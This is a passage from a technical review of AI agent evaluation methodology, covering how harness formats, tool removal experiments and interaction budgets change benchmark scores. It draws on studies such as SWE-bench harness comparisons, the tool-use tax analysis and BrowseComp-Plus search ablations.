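| τ²-bench Telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

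The AgentBench rows have the clearest explanation. Zhu, Li and colleagues kept the tools' functions and the scoring rule the same but replaced a text-based action format with structured calls. The run logs suggest that most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 26.6-point gain came from fewer parsing failures.

On τ-bench Retail, GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o in the shared harness. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the expected format. That cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 35.2% to 44.0% in the same harness. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 27-point lead over its successor on the retail tasks more plausibly means that the harness suited GPT-4o badly than that GPT-3.5-Turbo is better at those tasks.

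The "original" scores are the ones the benchmarks reported, so the model behind a name may have changed before the later runs. The prompts, memory and limits changed along with the call format. The table therefore shows how much a whole harness can shift a score, but doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

Most of these models are now old. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, is the most recent, and its large losses suggest that newer models can be sensitive too. Across all the benchmarks it ran in UniACE, parsing failures were the largest category, at 37.8% of its failures, and another 24.5% came from reaching the step limit.

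Zhang and colleagues ran three 2026 models of similar reported ability in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness has long tool descriptions and no retries. The improved harness shortens the descriptions and the history, and retries failed calls. The full harness also makes the agent check its work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
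|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model leads in each column. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5. In six of the nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses, the models switched order. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. The changes in ranking are therefore weaker evidence than the overall rise in scores from left to right. The move from the minimal to the improved harness comes closest to changing only the format. It added 3.5 to 7 points, though retries contributed to that gain.

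### Changing only the interface

A cleaner experiment gives the model the same information in different forms. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) generated a prose description and a JSON Schema from a single specification of each tool. A third condition used the schema and returned detailed errors that named the faulty field. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose small software problems in a sandbox with fixed replies.

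The experiment was a pilot with eight tasks and one very small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The model solved none of the tasks in any condition. Malformed calls fell from an average of 5.39 with prose to 3.72 with the schema, but well-formed calls that didn't help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Their total rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.8, so the schema seems mostly to have turned malformed calls into unhelpful ones. The detailed errors left both averages unchanged. A more capable model might use them, but this experiment didn't test one.

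A schema in the prompt only describes a valid call. The serving software can also enforce the schema by blocking any output that would violate it. Wang and Sang tested enforcement with Llama-3.1-8B on the coding problems. In 22 of 100 cases, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write instead of the tool that runs tests. An explicit warning in the tool description made almost no difference, and an instruction to reason first raised the number of these mistakes from 23 to 59. Enforcing the schema cut these mistakes from 22 to zero and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61.

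*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some open models stop calling tools altogether when the software enables tool calls but also requires output to follow a JSON Schema. Enforcing the schema blocks the text that would begin a call, so the model's replies have perfect syntax but contain no tool calls.

With more capable models, the interface may affect the average score less than it affects reliability and cost. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) built six interfaces that allow roughly the same actions on a code repository. One offers only a command line, a second adds simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and a third accepts only Python code. The others add a search assistant or a place for notes. Each of three models attempted 65 tasks ten times with every interface, for 11,700 attempts in total.

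Success rates were similar across the interfaces, but the simple file tools made success more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the estimated chance of solving the same task nine times in a row rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were about three points or less. The Python interface needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens for similar results, so it could score higher than the command line under a tight step limit.

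*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which extends ToolSandbox to tasks with images, compared Python code with structured calls on recent models, including three from 2026. The better choice depended on the model. Code raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 7.7 points and that of the largest Qwen 3.5 model by 6.6. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.2 points, while Kimi K2.6 did better with structured calls. The standard deviation across repeated runs was below 1.3 points, so the two larger gains are unlikely to be noise. The structured version also includes a tool for running code, so the experiment compares two ways of sending actions and doesn't show what happens without code.

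Ma and colleagues also merged their 511 tools into sets of 276, 165 and finally 30, without changing what the tools could do. Success rates changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. The combined number of steps taken by the agent and the simulated user fell from 27.8 to 23.3 for GPT-5.4 but rose from 50.4 to 61.4 for Qwen with the smallest set. In all versions, the agent finds tools through a search function and only a limited number are active at once, so the result doesn't show whether a model can handle 511 definitions in its prompt.

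### The case for and against a common harness

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that all models should use the same format, even if the best format varies between models, because otherwise a gap between two scores has no clear cause. They compare a common harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air speed and temperature constant to compare wings. They propose fixing the prompt structure, memory and parsing, and leaving the tasks and tools to each benchmark. The harness would have numbered releases, and nobody would directly compare scores from different releases.

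Ma and colleagues follow this approach in their main comparison and give every model the same harness. They acknowledge that the scores may therefore be lower than each model could reach with a harness designed for it.

Giving every model the same prompt format and tool interface can still favour one model, because it may have seen thousands of examples of one harness's format during training and none of another's. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with four coding models and the two base models they were trained from, running each on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses.

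| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego and Nebius-30B were trained on runs in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode because of a parser mismatch, and most of its attempts there contained no tool call that the harness could parse. Nebius-30B's score fell 29 points in mini-SWE-agent. No model came first in all four harnesses, so the choice of a common harness would largely have determined which model ranked first.

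Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation between harnesses to the additional training, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. But the base models also had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the three models built on it kept between 31% and 71%. Every trained model beat its base model in every harness, except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. SWE-Lego's advantage over its base model was larger in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. So the gains from training in one harness often carried over to others, though by very different amounts.

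These results come from open models of about 30 billion parameters, and they don't show how large the effect is for leading commercial models. The effect may depend on model size. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that work in a terminal, reports that two simple harnesses beat Terminus-2, the usual choice for this kind of model. The paper suggests that Terminus-2's complicated tool formats are especially hard for smaller models. If so, a shared harness with demanding syntax would exaggerate the advantage of larger models.

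Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, propose detecting dependence on a familiar format by making small changes to the interface while keeping the meaning of the task and the effects of each action the same. A model that has memorized a pattern of calls should do worse after the changes, while one that understands the tools should do about as well as before.

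When a parser rejects a correct repair, the failure is a measurement error for someone who wants to know which model is best at fixing bugs, but a real weakness for someone who needs an agent that can adapt to unfamiliar tools.

The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because even the common harness that Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend adapts the call syntax to the model. That harness is smolagents, whose tool-calling agent uses a provider's own structured calls where they exist and JSON in plain text where they don't. The same principle would justify giving Qwen2.5-Coder its matching template and parser, while the tools, error messages, history and limits stay the same for every model.

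### Disclosure, several harnesses or the best one

Zhang and colleagues want every score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the tools, the handling of history, the retry rules and other settings. The card might not have exposed the failure Wang and Sang found, because a card naming the parser that the documentation recommends would have looked fine.

For that reason, Wang and Sang also ask evaluators to report how many outputs contained an intended call, how many calls the parser accepted and how many the harness ran. They provide a short test to run before an evaluation. It sends a request that should produce a known call, checks the name and arguments returned, then repeats the request with a tool call required. The test can catch a complete failure with little effort, but a format that only makes a model less effective could still pass.

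Running every model in several harnesses shows whether the models' ranking stays the same across them. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in at least two harnesses and reporting the number of ranking reversals alongside the scores. Each added harness requires more runs, and an average across harnesses depends heavily on which ones the evaluator includes. SWE-Lego has the lowest average of the four trained models, 35.7%, over the four harnesses that Thangarajah and colleagues used. It has the highest, 44.8%, almost six points ahead of the next model, if the average leaves out OpenCode, where the parser couldn't read most of SWE-Lego's calls. The separate scores for each harness are more useful here than either average.

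Another option is to report each model's best score. In the same data, the four trained models' best results range from 49.7% to 54.2%, a much smaller spread than in any of the harnesses other than OpenHands. This comes closer to what each model can do, but it rewards trying more harnesses. If Ŝ₁, …, Ŝₖ are unbiased estimates of a model's true scores S₁, …, Sₖ in *k* harnesses, then

E[max(Ŝ₁, …, Ŝₖ)] ≥ max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

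so the best measured score is too high on average whenever luck can affect which harness comes out on top. A company that tries twenty harnesses for its own model and two for a rival's gives its own model more chances to be lucky, as well as a better fit. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator should try the same number of harnesses for each model, choose the best one on a separate set of tasks, and run only that one on the tasks that count.

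## Removing and restoring tools

With the prompt format fixed, an evaluator can test tool access, A, by running an agent with and without a tool. The difference in score usually mixes the tool's contribution with other effects, because removing the tool also changes the prompt, the amount the model writes and how closely the situation resembles its training.

### What each comparison isolates

An agent might answer questions about photographs and write Python code to enlarge part of an image. Removing the code tool also removes its definition from the prompt and its calls and results from the history. The model loses the extra round of reasoning that follows each result, too. If its developers trained it mostly on episodes with tools, it now has to work under conditions that were rare in its training. Removing the tool therefore changes F and B in the score function as well as A.

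An agent's token use can rise or fall sharply without its tools. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that DeepEyesV2, an agent of this kind, wrote an average of 445 tokens per question across 15 benchmarks with its tools and 413 when told not to use them. But on V* Bench, a test of fine detail in photographs, the average fell from 354 tokens to 56, while on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, it rose from 904 to 1,626. The two MathVision scores therefore reflect a difference in tool use and also a difference in length, since the agent wrote nearly twice as much without tools.

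Evaluators have five main ways to take away all or part of a tool's contribution:

| Condition | What the agent gets | What a comparison with the normal agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tools removed from the menu | No tool definitions and no way to call | The tool, its text in the prompt and the extra steps, all together |
| Tools forbidden by the prompt | An instruction to reason in text only | How well the same model copes without calls, in an unfamiliar setting |
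| Results blanked | Calls as usual, but empty or useless replies | The value of the information in the replies |
| Results supplied | The information, with no need to call for it | The cost of deciding when to call and writing the calls |
| Model trained without tools | Similar training data with no tool calls in it | The combined effect of tool training and tool access |

Blanking the results seems the cleanest test, because the prompt and the call format stay the same. But an agent that asks for a sum and gets nothing back may do worse than one that never asked, and the drop in score then overstates how much the sum helps. To supply results instead, the evaluator has to choose them. If the agent gets exactly the right documents, its score is closer to the best it could do with tools than to what it would do with ordinary calls. Training a second model without tools avoids putting either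 model in an unfamiliar setting, but it is expensive, and the two training runs will probably differ in other ways.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, makes the comparison inside a single episode. It asks the model for an answer just before a tool call and again after the result, and defines the value of the call as

Δ = r(answer after) − r(answer before)

where r is the score of an answer. Both answers share everything up to the call, so Δ leaves out anything the model had already worked out. It still includes the reasoning that the model does after seeing the result. *TACO* acknowledges this and describes Δ as the value of taking the tool branch, rather than the value of the tool's output alone.

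### Two image agents with and without their tools

Guo and colleagues ran DeepEyesV2 and a second agent, Thyme, on tasks involving photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. Both agents write code to manipulate images or calculate. The experiment had five conditions:

- the agent as released;
- the same agent with tools forbidden by the prompt;
- a "Pure-Text Reasoner" trained without tool calls;
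- recorded episodes with the results blanked;
- recorded episodes with the calls deleted and the results left in.

In the last two conditions, the model wrote a new final answer after the edit.

One episode shows why the researchers doubted that a tool call proves the tool was useful. The question asks what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The agent writes code that reloads and displays the same photograph, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on its first try.

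The average scores showed no consistent benefit from tools. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score from 33.1% to 41.5% on TreeBench, another photograph benchmark, and from 83.3% to 88.1% on the chart questions of ChartQA. But they lowered its score from 86.6% to 81.4% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and from 43.1% to 37.8% on the mathematics benchmark WeMath.

Two configurations can have the same average score but solve different problems, so Guo and colleagues also compared which problems each one solved. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by the tool-free version, the Pure-Text Reasoner or both; for Thyme, the share was 96.0%. The overlap was lower on some hard benchmarks. On MathVision, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were solved by neither alternative.

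Both headline figures need some qualification because they give the side without tools two chances at every problem. By the paper's counts for each benchmark, the tool-free version of DeepEyesV2 on its own solved about 85% of the problems that the normal version solved. Thyme's 96.0% is weak evidence about tools because Thyme hardly used them. It called a tool on only 804 questions, while DeepEyesV2 called one on 28,144. Thyme solved about 17,000 problems in its normal condition, so fewer than one in twenty of those successes can have involved a tool call.

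The comparison is more informative for DeepEyesV2, which called a tool on nearly every question. On the questions where it did, its answers compare with those of its tool-free version as follows:

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong with tools | 9.4% | 29.0% |

The agent was right on 52.3 + 9.3 = 61.6% of these questions with tools and on 52.3 + 9.4 = 61.7% without them. The 52.3% cancels, which leaves

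change in accuracy = corrected − damaged = 9.3 − 9.4 = −0.1 points

The version with tools corrected about 2,600 answers and introduced about as many new errors. In total, 18.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but an evaluator who saw only the averages might conclude that tools made no difference.

Some of those answers would have changed even between two identical runs. Thyme made no tool calls on LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, so editing its calls and results could not affect its score. Yet it scored 48.3% in the normal condition, 50.6% with results "blanked" and 47.2% with calls "deleted". On the mathematics and logic benchmarks together, it called a tool on fewer than one question in a hundred, but about 10% of its answers changed between right and wrong when Guo and colleagues deleted the calls. Chance could therefore explain a good part of DeepEyesV2's 18.7%.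 To find out how much, Guo and colleagues would have needed to compare which questions the model solved in two runs with the tools on.

Some effects of the edits were too large for this explanation. On DynaMath, a set of about 5,000 visual mathematics questions, DeepEyesV2 scored 57.6% normally, 57.5% with blank results and 48.4% with the calls deleted. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that DeepEyesV2 depends more on the format of calling than on what the tool returns. Alternatively, the code itself may help, since a program that sets up a calculation contains the method for solving the problem, even if nobody runs it. A result that appears without a call is also unlike anything in the agent's training, which could explain the nine-point drop.

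Guo and colleagues also had a larger model judge what each call contributed, and people checked 40% of its labels. Where the judge labeled a tool's information as new, correct and used by the agent, the tool-free version of DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems. Most of these calls were therefore unnecessary, though they may have helped.

The findings cover two agents built on small models, and a larger model may be better at judging when it needs a tool. Guo and colleagues started the Pure-Text Reasoner from a model with 7 billion parameters to match DeepEyesV2, but it isn't an exact control. They had another model rewrite its training examples and used only 30,000 of the 82,000 problems from the second stage of DeepEyesV2's training. The findings are also limited to tasks where every question came with its image, so the tools could enlarge or measure what was in the image but couldn't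 fetch a missing fact.

### The cost of calling a tool

An agent can do worse with a tool than without it, even when the tool supplies correct information. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure why. They call the drop in performance the "tool-use tax" and split it into the loss from the prompt format, the loss from the calling protocol and the gain from running the tool.

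Three models were tested on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA. Each problem appeared in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences, which gave general background, paraphrased the facts, described similar events involving other people, or added rumours. The agent had a calculator for the mathematics problems. For HotpotQA, it could search and read sentences, compare values and calculate.

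The main comparison has four conditions, each of which adds one component. These are the accuracies on the mathematics problems, averaged over the five versions:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt format, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls allowed, results blanked | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
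| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Each component of the tax is the difference between neighbouring rows:

Δ_format = Acc(tool-style format) − Acc(reasoning)

Δ_protocol = Acc(results blanked) − Acc(tool-style format)

Δ_execution = Acc(working tool) − Acc(results blanked)

Their sum is the full difference between using the tool and reasoning without it, because the middle terms cancel. For Qwen3-4B, the calculation is

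−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points

The corresponding totals were −15.64 for Qwen3-32B and −14.12 for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, the losses were much smaller, between 0.62 and 2.47 points.

To explain why a working calculator recovered so little, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues looked at the problems that each model solved with the calculator but not with blank results. Step-by-step reasoning also solved 89.6% of these with the smaller Qwen model, 94.0% with the larger one and 95.4% with GPT-4.1-mini, so the calculator mostly helped with sums that the models could already do. On HotpotQA, the share was lower for the two stronger models, at 67.2% for the larger Qwen model and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, although the GPT-4.1-mini figure is based on only 57 questions.

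The results show clearly that these agents did worse with a calculator. The division into three costs is harder to accept, because blanking the results affects two of the terms in opposite directions. An agent that relies on its calculator will fail when the calculator returns nothing, which makes Δ_protocol very negative. Restoring the results repairs the same damage and makes Δ_execution very positive. No working agent ever pays the first cost without getting the second benefit. Adding the two together compares the working agent directly with the tool-style prompt:

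| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the prompt format | −0.60 | −12.84 | −3.96 |
| Protocol and execution combined | −32.76 | −2.80 | −10.16 |

For Qwen3-32B, most of the loss now comes from the prompt format, whereas the original division attributes the largest loss to the protocol.

The prompt without tools requires step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The agent's prompt requires the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to "compute in your head", and its reply format puts the explanation after the answer. The agents averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 calls per problem, although many problems take several steps. Part of the "tax" may therefore come from an instruction that discouraged reasoning, and a prompt that allowed both reasoning and tool use might reduce it considerably.

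A further test partly supports this explanation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when an agent was about to stop too early and make it continue. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and asking the agent to reflect in words between calls raised it to 74.9%. Both changes gave the model more opportunity to reason, but they also changed the budget by giving it more steps.

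The distracting sentences don't seem to cause the loss. On the original problems, which have no distractors, GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points with the calculator, compared with an average of 14.1 across all versions. The other two models also lost more on the original problems than on average. The results therefore apply more generally to calculator use under these prompts, but they come from easy arithmetic, where a tool can't help much.

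### When access decides the outcome

A tool should be more valuable when the model cannot do the same work in text. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that access to tools such as a Python interpreter strictly enlarges the set of solutions that a model can feasibly produce. A short program can carry out some strategies that need too many written steps for a text-only model to complete in practice. In their experiments on hard mathematics problems, the tool-using model does much better than the text-only model, even when both get several attempts at each problem.

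*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on 329 problems of this kind, with and without a Python sandbox that included general constraint solvers. A typical problem asks for an arrangement that satisfies many constraints, or for a correct statement that none exists. The sandbox raised accuracy by an average of 28 points for the six leading models and about 20 points for all twelve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, rising from 18.5% to 70.5% and from eleventh place to fourth. Grok 4.20 gained 8.5 points but fell from second place to fifth.

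Without tools, Sonnet judged correctly whether a solution existed in 72.0% of the problems but rarely produced a valid one, which the solver could do for it. Pati and colleagues ran Sonnet without extended thinking, its option for reasoning at length before answering, and they suggest that the tool made up for the missing reasoning. Sonnet's 52-point gain from tools might have been smaller if the version without them had been able to think for longer. On an easier set of problems in the same experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 71.8% when it had the sandbox.

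To answer questions about obscure facts, an agent has to find information as well as process it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Annotators spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contained the evidence for each question, and the other documents are plausible distractors. An evaluator can therefore change the search tool while keeping the documents, questions and prompt the same.

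One study compared BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. It also tested two language models with all the evidence documents directly in the prompt.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
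| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Every model did better with the stronger search tool. The first three also made fewer searches with it, so their gains didn't come from extra searching. GPT-4.1's score rose to 93.5% when it was given the evidence, so its failures came mainly from not finding the documents. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B was 25 points with the stronger search tool but only 10 when both were given the evidence. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, so most of its disadvantage came from searching so little.

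Chen and colleagues also added a tool. The search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, and the new tool opens the whole text. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 10.4% to 11.7%, because Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions. An access ablation measures how well a particular model uses the tool, so a small effect doesn't mean that the tool would be of little use to other models.

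*CORE* (2026) tests search agents for research questions on the original BrowseComp-Plus collection and on a version that places the questions in a web collection of 553 million documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to test replacing the search engine with ordinary command-line tools that look for exact words and open files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.0% and the cost fell by 29%.

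Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared which questions each agent answered, which the average doesn't show. The agent with command-line tools answered 176 questions that the search-engine agent missed, and missed 76 that the search-engine agent answered. For 142 of the 176, the search engine had found at least one document containing the answer, and for 59 it had found all such documents. Better access to documents therefore explains only some of the gain. They attribute the rest to the command-line agent's ability to look for exact details inside a document and check them.

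Sonnet used the command-line tools in Claude Code and the search engine in the benchmark's own harness, so the harness could also have contributed to the difference. A smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions limited the agent to opening files and searching for text patterns. The agent scored 61%, compared with 45% with the search engine, using nearly the same number of tool calls and at a lower cost per question. The full command line raised the score to 73% but nearly doubled the number of calls. The advantage of command-line tools also depends on the size of the collection. When the collection was enlarged to 400,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy with these tools fell to 37.5% on a sample of 100 questions.

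### Finding the evidence and using it

An evaluator can also keep the tools the same and change only what they can reach. Hua and Lian (*WorkWorlds*, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company's files from historical records and gave agents eight tasks based on real events there. In one condition, the agent had everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which was 775 files in some roles. In the other, it had about nine files an expert had picked for the task. Two experts each made their own selection.

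Three agents completed 192 runs, and graders marked each run against a list of criteria, making 864 judgments in each condition. The pass rate was 68.0% with all the files and 76.7% with the experts' files. Hua and Lian had also listed the evidence needed for each criterion, so they could check whether an agent had read it. Agents read the needed evidence for 72.8% of the criteria with all the files and 90.4% with the experts' files.

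| | All the employee's files | Experts' files |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence and passed | 517 | 634 |
| Read the evidence and failed | 97 | 133 |
| Did not read the evidence and passed | 53 | 18 |
| Did not read the evidence and failed | 175 | 63 |

The counts leave out the few cases where the record didn't show what the agent had read. Agents that read the evidence passed 84.2% of the time with all the files and 82.7% with the experts' files. The difference between the conditions came from agents failing without having read the evidence, which happened 175 times with all the files and 63 times with the experts' files.

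The effect of access can be estimated with a simple average. If *a* is the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, *p₁* its pass rate with the evidence and *p₀* its pass rate without it, then

pass rate = a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₀

With all the files, p₁ is 84.2% and p₀ is 53 out of 228, or 23.2%. Replacing the observed *a* with the 90.4% from the experts' files gives

0.904 × 84.2 + 0.096 × 23.2 ≈ 78.4%

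This is slightly above the agents' raw pass rate of 76.9% with the experts' files. Hua and Lian conclude that the difference in access accounts for the whole gap in pass rates.

The calculation assumes that the agents would have used the missing evidence as well as they used the evidence they found. That may be too optimistic, because evidence that is hard to find may also be hard to interpret. In one task, about defending a validation decision, agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but their pass rate was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out records that put the evidence in context. With eight tasks from one company, the 95% interval for the overall difference in pass rates is also wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

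The gap between agents also depended on which files they had. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but only 7.7 with the experts' files. Supplying the right files removes some of the advantage of an agent that is good at finding them. Each agent ran in a different harness, so the lead can't be attributed to the model alone.

### What an access ablation should report

These experiments would be hard to interpret from two averages alone, so an evaluator should record whether the agent solved each task with the tool and without it, and publish the counts of all four combinations. The counts of tasks solved only with the tool and only without it show whether the tool did nothing or helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Comparing two runs with the tool switched on gives a baseline for how many answers change by chance. To test fairly whether the tool extends what the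 agent can solve, the evaluator should also allow the same number of attempts with and without it. If the agent gets two attempts at each problem without tools but only one with them, it will appear to need the tools for fewer of the solved problems.

The two conditions also need comparable token budgets. The simplest way is to cut both off at the same total, although a model without tools may stop long before the limit. The evaluator can let it use the remaining tokens for longer reasoning or further attempts, and report how many tokens each condition used. The total should include the text of tool results, because the model has to read it. Guo and colleagues count only the tokens the model wrote.

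Finally, the evaluator needs to know whether the model could do the task without the tool. For search tasks, this means asking the questions "closed-book", without documents or search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions from memory and gained 28.5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points. Their totals with search differ by only about three points, although search contributed far more to DeepSeek's.

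Evaluators can use the same check to choose a model or filter the tasks. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a comparison of search agents, needed a fixed model to write answers from the evidence the agents collected. It rejected a DeepSeek model that got 36.7% of the answers right without any evidence, and chose Qwen3-32B, which got 18.6%. Even with Qwen3-32B, a poor search could still lead to a correct answer on nearly a fifth of the questions. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory for long case files, removed 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the files.

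This kind of filter misses some questions that models can answer closed-book. *RECON* instructed models to abstain when they weren't confident, so a question could survive even if a model would usually have guessed the answer. The filter also depends on which models the evaluator tries, and a newer model may know more. If evaluators instead keep all the questions and report closed-book successes separately, they don't have to settle the task set in advance, and later evaluators can repeat the check with their own model.

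## Varying the interaction budget

An agent with all the tools it needs can still fail if the harness stops it too early. The interaction budget, B in the score function, determines when the harness stops the agent. An evaluator can vary this budget to find out whether an agent failed because it couldn't do the task or because it ran out of steps, tokens or time.

### Units of budget

| Unit | What the limit counts | What it leaves open |
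|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls, each with the action that follows | How much the model reads and writes at each step |
| Tool calls | Calls that the harness runs, sometimes counted separately for each tool | The reasoning between calls and the length of the replies |
| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes in the episode | How long the episode takes |
| Completion cap | Tokens the model generates in one response | The number of responses |
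| Wall-clock time | Minutes from start to stop | The amount of work, which falls if the provider is slow |
| Submissions | Answers the agent may hand in | The work before each answer |

Equal step limits can allow very unequal amounts of computation, because in most harnesses the model rereads the conversation at every step. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens to the history, then over *n* steps the model reads

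np + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Suppose that two agents each have 20 steps and a prompt of 2,000 tokens. One has a search tool that returns short snippets, so each step adds 500 tokens, while the other opens whole pages and adds 3,000. The first agent reads 135,000 tokens and the second reads 610,000, about 4.5 times as many.

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of difference on a benchmark where agents investigate natural disasters using local files. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 21.3 model calls and 477,000 tokens per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged more calls (27.9) but fewer tokens (390,000).

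For a single model, one measure of budget use can rise while another falls. When Cui and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to high, its average calls per task fell from 17.2 to 15.0 and its tokens from 206,000 to 174,000, but its time per task rose from 424 to 571 seconds. Its overall score rose from 63.1 to 73.8. A tight time limit would therefore penalize the high setting, while a tight step limit would penalize the medium one.

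### Three ways to apply a limit

An evaluator can score an agent at 1 million and 10 million tokens by truncating finished episodes, enforcing a limit without telling the agent, or enforcing a limit and telling the agent. These methods give different curves of score against budget.

To truncate, the evaluator lets every episode run to 10 million tokens and records when the agent first succeeds. An episode that first succeeds at 3 million tokens counts as a failure under a 1-million-token budget and a success under a 10-million-token budget. One set of runs therefore gives the whole curve of success rate against budget, which can never fall as the budget grows. But truncation assumes that an agent stopped at 1 million tokens would have had nothing useful to submit.

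With an enforced limit, the harness really does stop the agent, and it often asks for a last answer. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, a benchmark of research questions about scientific papers, give an agent that has used all its steps one more response in which to summarize its work and answer. If T is the point at which the agent would first succeed without a limit, and *g* is the chance that a forced answer is right in the episodes that haven't succeeded by *b*, then

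truncated score at b = P(T ≤ b)

enforced score at b = P(T ≤ b) + P(T > b)·g

If 40% of episodes succeed within the limit and a quarter of the forced answers are right, the truncated score is 40% and the enforced score is 55%. The enforced curve requires new episodes at every limit, so it takes more compute to produce and can dip by chance.

Telling the agent its limit changes its behaviour from the first step, so episodes in which it didn't know the limit can't predict the result. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) measured the difference with a "Budget Tracker" that shows the agent, after each tool reply, how many calls it has used and how many remain. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini-3-Flash fixed 36.8% of the bugs without the tracker and 55.4% with it. It made about 46 calls on average in both conditions, so the gain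 came from using the calls differently. With a limit of 70 calls, it fixed 63.0% without the tracker and 70.0% with it.

Besides reporting counts, the tracker opens with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, and each update includes an instruction to make the best use of resources. Giving a control group the same advice without the counts would separate the two effects. The gains on web search were also much smaller. On BrowseComp, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score rose from 12.6% to 14.6% with the tracker, with a spread of 1.2 points between runs in each condition. However, scores were higher with the tracker in all nine comparisons across three models and three search benchmarks.

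### The AI Security Institute study

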